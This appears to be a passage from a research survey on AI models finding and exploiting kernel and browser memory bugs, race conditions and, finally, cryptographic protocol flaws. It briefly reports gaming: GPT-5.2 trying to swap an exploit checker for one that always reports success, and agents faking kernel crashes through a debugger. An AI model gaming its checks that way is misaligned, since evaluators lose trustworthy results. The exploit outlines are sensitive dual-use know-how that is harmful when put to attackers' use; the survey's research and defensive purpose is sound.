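Researchers tried to automate this work for years before language models could do it. In 2018, Heelan, Tom Melham and Daniel Kroening treated heap layout as a search problem, trying random sequences of allocations and releases until two chosen objects were side by side. MAZE (2021) turned the problem into equations instead. For the Linux kernel, FUZE (2018) helped researchers exploit use-after-free bugs, SLAKE (2019) helped them arrange objects in the heap, and KOOBE (2020) dealt with out-of-bounds writes. *PrimSynth* (2026), a system that uses agents to build kernel exploit primitives, cites all three.

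These tools did useful parts of the job, but none could turn an arbitrary memory bug into an exploit. Wang and colleagues note that some earlier exploit generators even relied on a heap layout fixed in advance. A language model can read the source code to identify objects that might fit, then use a debugger to find where they are in memory. It can also change its plan when an object is the wrong size.

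### Finding use-after-free bugs

The best-known early test measured only whether a model could notice a bug, the first part of the problem. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability* (Heelan, May 2025) tested OpenAI's o3 on ksmbd, a part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. Heelan already knew of one use-after-free there, in the code that logs users in through the Kerberos authentication system. The program freed a record describing the user, but under certain conditions other code could still access it.

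Heelan gave o3 about 3,300 lines of code and told it to look for use-after-free bugs. o3 had no tools and could not run the code. It found the bug in eight of 100 runs. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found it in three of 100, and the older Sonnet 3.5 never found it. Heelan also counted 66 o3 runs that reported no bug and 28 that reported a false one. The o3 counts add up to 102, so at least one of them is slightly off.

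Heelan then gave o3 about 12,000 lines, including the code for all the other commands, and it found the known bug only once in 100 runs. But the other reports included a use-after-free he had not known about, in the code that logs users out. Two connections can share one session. If one logs out while the other is still working, the kernel frees the user record that the other is using.

Heelan, an experienced researcher who had found the first bug by hand, also learned from the new report that his fix for it was flawed. He had proposed clearing the pointer after freeing the record, but another connection could still use the pointer between the two steps. Some of o3's reports on the first bug had described this problem, while others contained the same mistake.

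A year later, OpenAI's models found a 23-year-old use-after-free bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, according to the company's *Patch the Planet* (2026). The bug was in the kernel's semaphores, which programs use to coordinate access to shared resources. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-57589* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, almost certainly describes the same bug, although it does not name the finder. A kernel function could sleep partway through its work, then wake and use memory that other code had freed in the meantime.

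OpenAI's researchers reproduced the bug and confirmed that an ordinary user could exploit it to gain full control of the machine. The company does not say whether a model or a person worked out the exploit, so the case is good evidence that models can find such a bug, but not that they can exploit it on their own.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found an even older bug, 27 years old, in the OpenBSD code that keeps track of missing network data. The kernel stores a list of gaps in the data that the other computer has received. A specially made message could delete the only gap on the list and, in the same step, make the kernel add a new one after it. This should have been impossible, because one number had to be both below one limit and above a higher one. But the kernel compared numbers by subtracting them, and a sufficiently distant number made the subtraction overflow, so it passed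 both tests.

This bug also involves an object that the kernel has just freed, but it is not an exploitable use-after-free. The pointer was null by the time the kernel tried to write through it, so the machine crashed, and there was no freed slot for an attacker to refill. An outsider could use the bug to take a server offline repeatedly, but Carlini and colleagues do not claim that it allowed a takeover. The run that found it cost less than $50, though the whole search cost more.

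### Exploits that needed little heap work

Some early successful exploits avoided the heap-layout problem. One was Mythos Preview's exploit for CVE-2026-4747, a 17-year-old out-of-bounds write in FreeBSD's file server. The server accepted up to 400 bytes of data from a network message and copied them into a space with room for only 96. Up to 304 extra bytes could spill onto the stack, where a program also keeps the address to which a function will return, so the exploit didn't depend on moving another object into position.

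Two common defences were also missing. FreeBSD does not randomise the kernel's location in memory, and its compiler had not added the usual check for overwritten stack data to this function. The model still had to obtain some information about the server to reach the bug, and it had to split the exploit across six messages because the exploit was too large for one. Carlini and colleagues say that the model found and exploited the bug without human help after the initial request. An outside company had already exploited the same bug with Claude Opus 4.6, but that model needed human guidance.

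*Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 access to vulnerabilities that the model had found in Firefox and asked it to exploit them. The target was a stripped-down version of Firefox's JavaScript shell, without some of the browser's usual defences. To succeed, the model had to read a secret file and write a copy elsewhere. Anthropic ran the test about 350 times, with various hints about where to look, and Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit only twice. Five other Claude models, including Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, failed.

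CVE-2026-2796 is a type confusion in Firefox's handling of WebAssembly, the kind of bug on which the weaker models did best in ExploitBench. WebAssembly modules can call one another's functions, and Firefox checks that the types of data they exchange match. When a module received a function inside a certain JavaScript wrapper, Firefox removed the wrapper to save time but did not check the function inside it. One module could then send an ordinary number, and the other would treat it as the address of an object.

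This gave the model an unusually good start. It made small changes to the original crashing example to build one function that revealed an object's address and another that made Firefox treat a chosen address as an object. Both worked on the first test. The model then used the same confusion to read and write memory.

Opus 4.6 first tried to exploit a use-after-free by refilling the freed memory with a different kind of object to create a type confusion. It then switched to CVE-2026-2796, which already provided a type confusion. Ben Asher and colleagues suspect that this made the bug easier to exploit, since it required no sophisticated arrangement of the heap. This suggests that heap layout was still a serious obstacle for Opus 4.6, although the researchers say they do not know why it failed on the other bugs.

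### Exploiting use-after-free bugs

An older model had already managed the whole process on a smaller program. In January 2026, Heelan's *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* reported tests of Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on a zero-day bug in QuickJS, a small JavaScript engine. One of Heelan's agents had found the bug, so the models could not have memorised an exploit for it.

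The bug was in a function that changes one element of an array. The function found the element's address before converting the new value to a number. That conversion could run an attacker's script, which could shrink the array. The allocator might then leave the array in place or move it. The function still wrote to the old address, which might by then belong to another object.

Heelan gave each agent a bug report and an input that triggered the bug, but no advice on the allocator or on exploitation. He usually ran ten agents per model on each task and limited each run to 30 million tokens, which cost about $30 with Opus 4.5. According to *Anamnesis*, his technical write-up, the agents found several ways to use the different outcomes of shrinking the array. Together, the two models wrote more than 40 exploits across six sets of conditions. GPT-5.2 succeeded under all six and Opus 4.5 under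 four. The fastest exploit took about half an hour.

The agents also tried to cheat. In one test, a second model checked whether the exploit contained fixed addresses, and GPT-5.2 tried to replace the software behind this check with a version that always reported success. Ben Asher and colleagues likewise had to strengthen their checker several times. Without reliable checkers, both experiments could have counted false successes.

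Heelan had no commercial interest in either model's score. He warns against applying the result directly to Chrome or Firefox, whose JavaScript engines have at least ten times as much code as QuickJS. In QuickJS, an attacker's script can also create and free objects at will, without other programs disturbing the heap. His experiments show that by January 2026 models could reason about refilling memory, at least where they had good control over the heap.

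*MAD Bugs*, from the security company Calif, reports a similar result. A Calif researcher had Claude attack Ladybird, a new browser that shares no code with the well-known engines. Calif chose Ladybird partly because it knew of no published exploits that Claude could have learned from, though it later found that someone else had exploited the browser first. Claude exploited a use-after-free within a few hours. As in QuickJS, the program kept an old address after the memory behind an array had changed.

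Heap layout is harder to control in the Linux kernel. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known kernel memory bugs from 2024 and 2025. The model chose 40 that looked exploitable and tried to turn each into a local privilege escalation. More than half of the attempts succeeded, and the researchers described two in detail, one using an out-of-bounds access and the other a use-after-free.

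The out-of-bounds bug allowed changes to single bits of memory exactly one page beyond an object. Mythos Preview arranged memory so that the next page was likely to be a page table, where the kernel records which memory a program may change. The model could not see whether this had worked, so it changed bits beyond each of 256 objects and checked whether its own access to memory changed. Once it found the right object, one more change gave it permission to alter a program that runs with full control of the machine. The work took half a day and cost less than $1,000.

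The use-after-free revealed one byte from a freed network buffer. The kernel keeps these buffers in a separate group, so objects of other types cannot normally reuse their slots. Mythos Preview emptied a whole page of buffers so that the allocator gave the page back, then claimed the page for memory it could write to directly. It could then make the kernel treat whatever it wrote as a network buffer, and read most of the kernel's memory one byte at a time. It used a second use-after-free to gain control. This took less than a day and cost under $2,000.

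The second exploit was harder and cost more because it combined two bugs, but the model still completed it. However, Anthropic chose these two examples because they were impressive, and both required a network permission that most well-protected machines do not give to ordinary users. The bugs were also public, and for a few other bugs the model consulted published instructions. Anthropic says the model wrote similarly sophisticated exploits for zero-days, where it could not have relied on such instructions.

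### Does use-after-free mark a ceiling?

*No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) describes an agent using Opus 4.6 that struggled to refill a freed network buffer in the Linux kernel. It tried two other kinds of object, but the kernel allocates both from different groups of memory slots than the buffer's. The agent discovered such mismatches only when something failed, whereas a trained expert could have ruled them out at once. It made progress after a person explained how the allocator worked and suggested using another network buffer. The finished exploit won a reward in kernelCTF, Google's contest for Linux kernel exploits.

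The paper concludes that exploiting complex bugs in a well-defended kernel still requires human expertise at critical steps. It came out in October 2026, but its evidence on this point comes from Opus 4.6, a model released early that year. In April, Mythos Preview had solved the closely related problem of moving memory from one group of slots to another without help. Opus 4.6's lack of the necessary knowledge therefore doesn't show that use-after-free bugs are beyond language models in general.

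Models quickly became better at exploiting Firefox bugs. Mythos Preview succeeded regularly, producing 181 working exploits on the same set of bugs that Opus 4.6 had exploited only twice in several hundred attempts. In 29 more attempts, it controlled values in the processor's registers but did not produce a working exploit. These figures count attempts, not different bugs, and the test again left out the browser's sandbox. More recently, *Aftershock* (2026) found that agents could turn Linux kernel memory bugs into local privilege escalations on Android, which restricts programs more tightly than ordinary Linux does.

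Much of the evidence about the strongest models comes from the companies that built them. Anthropic tested its own models on Firefox, FreeBSD, OpenBSD and the 100 Linux bugs, and OpenAI reported the semaphore bug. The independent tests by Heelan and Calif involved smaller targets. Cheng and colleagues explain that Anthropic ran the ExploitGym tests of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, so ExploitGym is not entirely independent. The only check on whether those runs had used the intended bug was by a Claude-based judge. The judge disagreed with human experts twice, both times by wrongly accepting an exploit, so Anthropic's totals may be slightly too high.

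Companies also choose their own test conditions. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 25.95% on ExploitGym, nearly twice the 13.4% that Wang and colleagues measured. OpenAI's figure may still be correct, but the gap is a good reason to give more weight to exploits that outsiders can run than to small differences between scores. Claims about the FreeBSD and OpenBSD bugs are easier to trust because the projects' maintainers can check them.

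Anthropic's failures are especially informative because the company had little reason to exaggerate them. Mythos Preview found many Linux kernel bugs that allowed writes to memory that should have been off limits, including buffer overflows, use-after-free bugs and double frees (freeing the same memory twice). An attacker could trigger many of these bugs over a network, but after several thousand scans the model had not exploited any of them remotely. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to the kernel's several layers of defence. Heap layout probably contributed too, because a remote attacker can only send messages, while a program already running on the machine can create and free many kinds of kernel object.

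The model also failed to exploit an out-of-bounds write it found in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps cloud customers' systems apart, even though the write reached the host machine's memory. The monitor was written in a memory-safe language, but the bug was in code that bypassed the language's protections. Anthropic considered an old FFmpeg bug hard to exploit because it allowed only a few bytes to be written out of bounds.

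In these tests, whether Mythos Preview failed depended less on the type of memory error than on how much of the heap the attacker could arrange, how much memory the bug could change and which defences remained. The failures date from April 2026, and stronger models released since then may be able to exploit some of those targets.

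## Race conditions

Some use-after-free bugs, such as the logout bug that o3 found in ksmbd, occur only when two operations happen in a particular order, so they are race conditions as well as memory errors. A person or model looking for one has to consider what the rest of the program might be doing at the same time, and also has to get the timing right to trigger it. In a test from early 2026, a capable agent reproduced fewer than a third of the Linux kernel races, compared with almost two thirds of the other bugs. Newer systems have found and exploited races, though in the best-documented cases a person helped.

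### A free between a check and a use

A program can do several things at once by running threads, which are sequences of instructions that take turns on one processor core or run side by side on several. The photo-sharing program from the previous section might use one thread to display a caption and another to delete it. The first thread checks that the caption exists, then reads it. The second frees the caption's memory and records that the caption is gone. These steps can happen in three orders.

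| Order of events | Result |
|---|---|
| Check, read, free | The user sees the caption just before it disappears |
| Free, check, read | The check fails, so the first thread never reads the caption |
| Check, free, read | The first thread reads freed memory |

The programmer will probably see only the first two orders during testing, because the check and the read may be a few billionths of a second apart. The usual fix is a lock, which only one thread can hold at a time. If the first thread holds the lock from the check to the read, and the second thread needs the same lock to free the caption, the third order is impossible.

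Real threads have many more steps. Two threads of 10 steps each take 20 steps in total, and each thread's own steps stay in sequence. An ordering therefore depends only on which 10 of the 20 places belong to the first thread:

C(20,10) = 20! / (10! × 10!) = 184,756

Two threads of 20 steps each can interleave in about 138 billion ways. Three threads of 10 steps each can interleave in about 5.6 trillion.

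The number of harmful orderings depends on where the check, the read and the free come in their threads. Suppose the check and the read are the first thread's fifth and sixth steps, and the free is the second thread's fifth. An ordering is harmful if the free falls between the check and the read. The nine steps before the free can then be arranged in 126 ways and the ten after it in 252, which makes 126 × 252 = 31,752 harmful orderings, or 17% of the total. But if the check and the read are the first thread's first two steps and the free is the second thread's last, only 10 orderings are harmful, or about one in 18,500.

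An exploit usually requires more precise timing than a crash, because the attacker has to refill the freed slot before the program uses it again. In the first of these examples, if the second thread refills the slot in its sixth step, immediately after the free, then the free and the refill must both happen between the check and the read. This halves the number of useful orderings to 15,876.

These counts treat every ordering as equally likely, but on a real computer some orderings are common and others almost never happen, because a core usually runs one thread for a long stretch before switching to another. When threads run on separate cores, how long the race window lasts matters more than the number of steps.

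### Why race detectors miss bugs and raise false alarms

*An End-to-End Approach for Fixing Concurrency Bugs via SHB-Based Context Extractor*, by Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), defines a data race as two accesses to the same memory by different threads, at least one of them a write, that may run concurrently without the protection of the same lock. Lockset methods track which locks each thread holds when it accesses shared memory. If no single lock was held during every access to a piece of memory, they report a possible race.

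Happens-before methods use the order of events instead. One event happens before another if it comes earlier in the same thread, or if the program's synchronisation forces that order, for example when one thread waits for another to finish. If A happens before B and B happens before C, then A happens before C. Two accesses are concurrent if no such chain connects them. A tool that applies this method to a running program raises few false alarms, but its results apply only to the run it observed. If the threads happened to take a lock in a safe order, the tool may treat two accesses as ordered even though another run could reverse them.

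Static analysis can consider runs that have never happened, but it has to work out which accesses could involve the same memory. Two pointers with different names may be aliases, meaning that they point to the same object, and two lock variables may likewise refer to the same lock. A tool produces many false warnings if it assumes that any two similar pointers might be aliases, and misses real races if it assumes that they are not.

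Even a correct warning of a data race may not be worth acting on. Li and colleagues cite studies that found most data races harmless. For example, two threads might update a page-view counter at the same time and occasionally lose a view, which may not matter.

A program can also have a serious race without any data race. In the bank example from the first section, each cash machine might lock the account to read the balance, release it, and lock it again to write the new balance. The same lock protects every access, but another withdrawal can still happen between the read and the write. Li and colleagues call this an atomicity violation, because a sequence that should be indivisible can be interrupted. They use a catalogue of 17 memory access patterns that covers every bug caused by interleaved accesses, apart from deadlocks, in which threads wait for each other forever. Fourteen of the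 patterns involve three or more accesses. The caption bug matches one of these, in which one thread reads, another writes, and the first reads again. Correct programs also contain such patterns, so a match calls for closer inspection but does not prove that there is a bug.

Read-copy-update (RCU), one of the most common of the Linux kernel's own locking schemes, lets threads read shared data without taking an ordinary lock. Code that frees an object must first wait for every thread that might still be reading it to finish. STAR Labs' *When AI Makes 0-Days Feel Like N-Days* (2026) describes a bug in net/sched, the part of the kernel that decides when to send network packets. One function looked up an object under RCU's protection. Other code held two ordinary locks while freeing the object but did not wait for the readers.

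A simple lockset tool would report that the two pieces of code had no lock in common, but it would report the same about the repaired version. As Mascellino (2026) explains in *AI-Assisted Bug Hunt Uncovers Linux Kernel 0-Day in net/sched*, the fix delays the free until the readers have finished, which does not give the two pieces of code a common lock. The tool would need to model RCU to distinguish the bug from the fix.

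A language model can often recognise such a scheme from the code and its comments, but the relevant lines may be scattered across a large program. Li and colleagues built an agent that addresses this in Java programs. It runs a program in many different thread orders until something fails, then uses a happens-before graph to select the code that could be involved. A language model then locates the cause and writes a repair. Selecting code this way removed more than 90% of the text the model would otherwise have had to read, and made its repairs 14% more accurate. The agent ignores locks when deciding what to leave out, because a misplaced lock is often the cause of the bug.

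### Why coverage gives no warning

Fuzzers normally use coverage to decide which inputs to keep, but coverage carries almost no information about a race. In the caption example, the program runs the same lines whether the free comes just after the read or just before it. A run that misses the race window by a nanosecond has the same coverage as one that misses it by a second, so the fuzzer cannot favor the closer attempt and may stop trying that input altogether.

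The two threads may also be doing very different jobs. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* describes a Linux race between code that sends data and code that changes the network's configuration. A fuzzer could run each piece of code without ever running both at the same time.

### Choosing thread orders at random

Testers are more likely to find a race condition if they control the scheduler, the software that decides which thread runs next. In *A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs* (2010), Sebastian Burckhardt and colleagues presented a scheduler with a guaranteed minimum chance of finding a bug. It gives every thread a random priority and always runs the highest-priority thread that is ready. At a few randomly chosen steps, it moves the running thread to the bottom of the order.

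The guarantee depends on the bug's depth, d, which is the smallest number of ordering conditions that are enough to trigger it. The caption bug has a depth of two: the check must come before the free, and the free before the read. For a program with n threads and at most k steps in total, each run triggers a bug of depth d with a probability of at least

1 / (n × k^(d−1))

The factor n arises because the scheduler must give the right thread the right starting priority. Each of the d−1 priority changes must then occur at the right step out of k.

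For the two threads of 10 steps, n is 2, k is 20 and d is 2, so the chance is at least one in 40 per run. This minimum is lower than the 17% in the first example but much higher than the one in 18,500 in the second. It holds wherever the important steps are.

The minimum chance of finding a bug falls quickly for longer programs and deeper bugs. With four threads and 10,000 steps, it is one in four for a bug of depth one, one in 40,000 for depth two and one in 400 million for depth three. An operating system may run far more than 10,000 steps while handling a few requests, so a tester has to choose a small part of it to examine. A model could help by suggesting which operations to run together.

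This method helps someone find a race and reproduce it on their own machine. An attacker usually can't replace the scheduler on the target, so they have to influence the timing through ordinary requests.

### Cheap attempts and costly crashes

Low odds do not protect a machine if the attacker can keep trying. Suppose that a race window lasts 10 nanoseconds and that the other thread's action comes at a random point in a period of 100 microseconds. Each attempt then has a chance of one in 10,000. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

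1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 1/10,000 and N = 30,000, this is about 95%. At 100 microseconds per attempt, the whole series takes three seconds.

The attacker's chances are much worse if failed attempts can crash the machine. If each failure has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a crash, a crash is ten times as likely as a success on any given attempt, so the chance of succeeding before the first crash is only about 9%. If every failure causes a crash, the attacker gets a single attempt with a one in 10,000 chance of success, at least until the machine restarts.

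With the STAR Labs bug, an attacker who frees an object but fails to refill its memory in time can usually try again. The failed attempt is usually harmless because each object in net/sched has a counter of the places still using it, and the lookup safely discards any object whose count is zero.

### Patch-to-PoC: 24 races among 100 kernel bugs

*Patch-to-PoC*, published in February 2026 by researchers at the University of California, Riverside, measured how well agents handle real races. It used 100 Linux kernel bugs from Google's kernelCTF contest. Someone had already exploited each bug, so an agent could not have failed because the bug was harmless.

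The agent started with the patch that fixed a bug, the programmer's message about the patch, and a copy of the kernel from just before the fix. It could read the source code, write and compile test programs, run them on a virtual machine and inspect the kernel with a debugger. It had up to ten hours per bug and no internet access. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max at a very high reasoning setting as their main model and GPT-5.1 Codex at a medium setting for comparison.

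The goal was to crash a kernel built with a sanitizer. The researchers read the records of the main model's successful runs to confirm that it had triggered the right bug. In four cases, which they counted as failures, an agent had faked a crash by using the debugger to alter the kernel's memory or call its functions.

GPT-5.1 Codex Max reproduced 56 of the 100 bugs in its first round, at an average cost of about $4 per bug. GPT-5.1 Codex reproduced 47.

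| Kind of bug | GPT-5.1 Codex Max | GPT-5.1 Codex |
|---|---|---|
| All races | 7 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| All other bugs | 49 of 76 | 42 of 76 |
| Out-of-bounds access, no race | 13 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Use-after-free or double free, no race | 36 of 60 | 29 of 60 |
| Use-after-free or double free, with a race | 6 of 22 | 4 of 22 |

If races were no harder than other bugs, a gap as large as the main model's would appear by chance in fewer than one in a hundred samples of this size. The kinds of memory error involved do not fully explain the gap. Almost all the races were also use-after-free or double-free bugs, which are hard in any case, but the main model reproduced 60% of such bugs without a race and 27% of those with one.

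Memorised solutions do not seem to have made much difference. The main model reproduced 59% of the bugs patched before its training data ended and 52% of those patched later, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Races made up almost the same share of both groups.

Repeating the test raised the main model's combined total to 63 bugs, because some of its 52 successes in the second round were on bugs it had missed in the first. A third attempt at the remaining bugs added one more, and further attempts added none. Running out of time was not the cause, since the longest run in the first round lasted 71 minutes of the ten hours allowed. This is good evidence of a plateau for one model in one harness, although a better model might succeed on more bugs.

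The agents could usually reach the faulty code. The main model set breakpoints, which pause the kernel at a chosen line, in 29 of its failed cases, and the kernel stopped at one or more of them in every case. Removing the debugger lowered the model's success rate by only one percentage point. The debugger could confirm that a line had run or show a variable's value, but it rarely helped with races, where the agent had to work out which operations needed to overlap and make them do so. Removing the messages that accompanied the patches had a larger effect, lowering the main model's total from 56 to 39.

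The researchers examined 13 publicly explained bugs that no version of the agent had reproduced. In eight cases, the agent had misunderstood the cause or worked out only part of it. In two, it had failed to hit a short race window, and in three, the test environment was at fault. Not all 13 bugs were races, but the split suggests that precise timing was a smaller problem than understanding the bug.

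One of the eight cases involved netfilter, the kernel's system for filtering network traffic. The patch and its message mentioned sets, which hold values such as network addresses. The agent concluded that a background clean-up task was using a set after another thread had freed it, and spent its effort trying to cause that error. According to the published exploit, the damaged object was a chain, which is a list of filtering rules. Neither the patch nor its message mentioned chains.

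Another bug occurred only if the kernel used a version of its encryption code that queued requests, and only if there were enough requests to fill the queue. Most runs looked at the general definitions of the encryption functions and missed this condition. One run read the code behind those definitions, found how the kernel chose between versions, and forced it to use the one that queued requests. That run had a simpler prompt, without the usual advice on how to investigate. It succeeded because it read a different part of the kernel, and better timing would not have helped the other runs.

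The agent reproduced seven races, but to exploit one, an attacker would still have to refill the freed object within the race window, and the reproductions do not show that the agent could do this. The agent had the patch, so the test also does not show how often it would have found the races unaided.

### Races that newer systems found and exploited

*No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* follows one race from discovery to exploit. The bug, CVE-2026-31419, was in the Linux bonding driver, which combines several network cards into one. In broadcast mode, the driver sends every packet through every card. To save work, it makes a copy for each card except the last, which gets the original. The original's memory is free once the last card has used the packet.

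The driver went through one list of cards but checked a different list, which could change, to find out which card was last. The error occurred if another thread added a card at the wrong moment.

| Moment | Sending thread | Configuration thread |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sends a copy through card A | |
| 2 | Finds that card B is last, sends the original and frees it | |
| 3 | | Adds card C, which becomes the last |
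| 4 | Finds that card C is last and uses the freed original again | |

The bug remained in the kernel from January 2022 to March 2026, despite constant fuzzing and several code reviews. The fix changed one condition so that the driver counts the cards before it starts and compares its position with that count.

The researchers found the race with Claude Opus 4.6 and a fuzzer. The model can identify related functions in the sending and configuration code and direct the fuzzer to run them together more often. This avoids part of the coverage problem because the model chooses what to test based on what the code means. The fuzzer still makes the many attempts needed to hit the timing window.

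The resulting crash report showed a use-after-free but included no reliable way to reproduce it. The agent suspected a race condition and wrote a program to test the idea. It failed many times but confirmed the cause within several hours, without human help.

The exploit was harder, because freeing the packet twice in quick succession set off a kernel safety check that killed the attacking process before it could refill the memory. The agent spent two days trying to get around this. A human expert then used an unrelated part of the networking code to delay the second free long enough to refill the memory. With this technique and the advice on memory allocation described in the previous section, the agent completed the exploit.

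The agent kept looking for a way to work within the existing timing. The expert found a way to change it, which required knowledge of a part of the kernel unrelated to the bug.

Lee Jia Jie found the net/sched race during an internship at STAR Labs, a security company in Singapore. The internship was his first work on the Linux kernel. He used AI to find the bug, write a program that triggered it and improve the odds of hitting the race. He wrote that the AI had found the bug, which was two to three years old, without much extra context. But he described the AI as "lacking in reasoning ability" and said that his own judgement was crucial when adjusting the exploit.

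At first, hitting the race took more than 15 minutes. Lee lengthened the window by making the kernel interrupt the reading thread partway through, stopped his threads from waiting for one another, and removed unnecessary work from each attempt. These changes cut the time to about five seconds. He does not say which of them came from the AI, so the 180-fold speedup can only be credited to Lee and the model together.

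The finished exploit gained full control of a laptop running CentOS Stream 9 in all ten of Lee's test runs. Six runs took 11 seconds or less, and the slowest took 111 seconds, probably because the processor had slowed down to avoid overheating. An attacker can therefore exploit a race reliably even when each attempt depends on chance. This exploit worked only if ordinary users were allowed to create their own isolated network environments and the kernel had two optional features. It also depended on the exact layout of one kernel build.

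Lee then looked for other places where the kernel freed an object immediately while readers relied on RCU. He found another use-after-free, in the kernel's performance-monitoring code, but it was difficult to control because it overwrote almost the whole object. Searching code for a known locking mistake does not require a run in which the race happens, so it suits a model that can read large amounts of code, but it will not find races that follow an unfamiliar pattern.

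Claude Mythos Preview appears to have gone further without human help. According to Carlini and colleagues, it gained full control of Linux and other operating systems by exploiting "subtle race conditions" and getting around the randomisation of memory addresses. They do not describe any of these races in detail, say how many there were, or give a success rate to compare with the seven out of 24 in *Patch-to-PoC*. Their test on 40 known Linux bugs does not separate races from other memory errors. The claim still matters because it contradicts the idea that exploiting a race always requires an expert to arrange the timing.

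Large searches cannot easily provide that rate either. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, from November 2026, describes the run that produced exploits for 948 Linux kernel bugs. Even an exact count of the races among them would not show what share of the kernel's races the agents could find, because nobody knows how many they missed. The number could be large. Calif's *A Race Within A Race* describes a race in the kernel's packet sockets, which let programs send and receive raw network data. The race appeared in 2005 and remained for about 20 years, until Quang Le, a researcher at Calif, found and exploited it and the kernel's developers fixed it in version 6.16.

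## Cryptographic protocols and the code that implements them

A cryptographic protocol can fail while every program involved does exactly what its designers intended, so there may be no crash to reveal the flaw, as there can be with a race condition. Language models have found many mistakes in cryptographic code and, since the summer of 2026, serious weaknesses in the mathematics it relies on. They have found far fewer flaws in the design of protocols, either because such flaws are harder for models to find or because few people have tested models on them.

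### Mathematics, design and code

A browser that opens a secure web page relies on a cipher, a protocol and a library, each of which can fail separately. A cipher such as AES is a mathematical procedure that scrambles data with a key. A protocol such as TLS sets out which messages the browser and the website exchange to agree on that key and confirm the site's identity. A library such as OpenSSL contains the code that carries out both.

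A weakness in a cipher's mathematics affects every protocol and program that uses the cipher, and the usual remedy is a different cipher or longer keys. A protocol flaw affects everyone who follows the protocol correctly, and fixing it may require changes at both ends of the connection. A coding mistake affects one library, and its developers can often fix the mistake in a few lines.

### Lowe's attack on the Needham–Schroeder protocol

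In 1978, Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a way for two people, say Alice and Bob, to confirm each other's identity over a network. Each person has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to them, and a private key, which only they can use to decrypt it. Below, Bob{…} means a message that only Bob can decrypt, and a and b are long random numbers that Alice and Bob choose for this conversation. Apart from the steps for looking up public keys, the protocol has three messages.

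| Message | Sender and receiver | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice to Bob | Bob{a, Alice} |
| 2 | Bob to Alice | Alice{a, b} |
| 3 | Alice to Bob | Bob{b} |

Alice trusts message 2 because only Bob could have decrypted message 1 and learned a. Bob trusts message 3 because only Alice could have decrypted message 2 and learned b. They can then use the two numbers as shared secrets.

The protocol's flaw went unnoticed for 17 years, even in a formal analysis that Needham co-wrote in 1989. In 1995, Gavin Lowe showed that if Alice starts a conversation with a dishonest user, here called Mallory, he can impersonate her.

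| Step | Sender and receiver | Content | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice to Mallory | Mallory{a, Alice} | Mallory learns a |
| 2 | Mallory to Bob | Bob{a, Alice} | Bob thinks Alice is contacting him |
| 3 | Bob to Alice, but Mallory intercepts it | Alice{a, b} | Mallory cannot read it |
| 4 | Mallory to Alice | Alice{a, b} | Alice sees a and takes this as Mallory's reply |
| 5 | Alice to Mallory | Mallory{b} | Mallory learns b |
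| 6 | Mallory to Bob | Bob{b} | Bob concludes that he is talking to Alice |

Bob now believes that only he and Alice know the two numbers. Lowe pointed out that if Bob is a bank, Mallory can use the numbers to request a transfer from Alice's account.

Nothing crashed, and nobody broke the encryption. Alice's program answered Mallory correctly, and Bob's program answered a valid request. A reviewer could compare every line of both programs with the protocol and find no mistake, because the problem is a missing piece of information in message 2. Lowe's repair adds Bob's name to that message:

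Alice{Bob, a, b}

At step 4, Alice expects a reply from Mallory but finds Bob's name, so she stops before revealing b.

### The Dolev–Yao attacker

A computer can look for such attacks only if someone first defines what an attacker can do. The standard definition comes from a 1983 paper by Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao. Their attacker controls the whole network and can intercept, replay, drop or rewrite any message. The attacker may also be a legitimate user, as Mallory is. Dolev and Yao assume the encryption is perfect, so the attacker can decrypt a message only with the right key.

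The attacker can join known pieces of data, separate them and encrypt them for anyone. Honest participants provide further opportunities, because they reply to messages. In the Needham–Schroeder protocol, three such replies matter:

1. Alice starts a conversation with Mallory, which gives the attacker Mallory{a, Alice}.
2. Anyone who sends Bob{x, Alice} gets back Alice{x, b}, whatever x is.
3. Anyone who sends Alice{a, y} in Alice's conversation with Mallory gets back Mallory{y}, whatever y is.

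A program can find Lowe's attack by matching the result of one rule to the condition of the next. The first rule reveals a to the attacker, Mallory, because he can decrypt messages encrypted for him. Mallory then encrypts a and Alice's name for Bob, and the second rule returns Alice{a, b}. This message fits the third rule if y is b, so Alice sends back Mallory{b}, which Mallory decrypts to learn b.

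After Lowe's repair, the second rule returns Alice{Bob, x, b}, but the third requires Alice{Mallory, a, y}. The names differ, so no choice of x and y makes these equal, and the third rule cannot use the second rule's output.

### How ProVerif and Tamarin search for attacks

ProVerif, which Bruno Blanchet introduced in 2001, combines rules like these until it either derives the secret or runs out of useful combinations. It can apply every rule any number of times, so a proof of secrecy covers unlimited simultaneous conversations. But some steps in a real conversation can happen only once, so ProVerif may find a chain of rules that no real conversation could follow, and someone has to check whether the attack is genuine.

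Tamarin, a prover from the early 2010s, keeps more precise track of events. Each rule lists the facts it needs and the facts it produces, and it can use up a fact such as "Alice is waiting for a reply". Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MASTA*, give an example of how a user states that a protocol keeps a secret:

∀x, i. Secret(x) @ i ⇒ ¬∃j. K(x) @ j

In words, if a participant ever marks a value x as secret, the attacker never knows x. Tamarin starts from a violation of this property and works backwards through the events that must have come before it. If every possible history leads to a contradiction, the property holds. Otherwise, Tamarin produces a history that describes the attack.

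Provers can thus act as the oracle that protocol flaws otherwise lack. They have also produced results on protocols that millions of people use. *MASTA* cites two design flaws that had practical consequences. One let outsiders track 5G subscribers, and the other let some contactless card payments go through without cardholder verification. *Less Effort, Shorter Proofs* (2026) lists TLS 1.3, Signal and Apple's iMessage among the protocols that researchers have verified with such tools.

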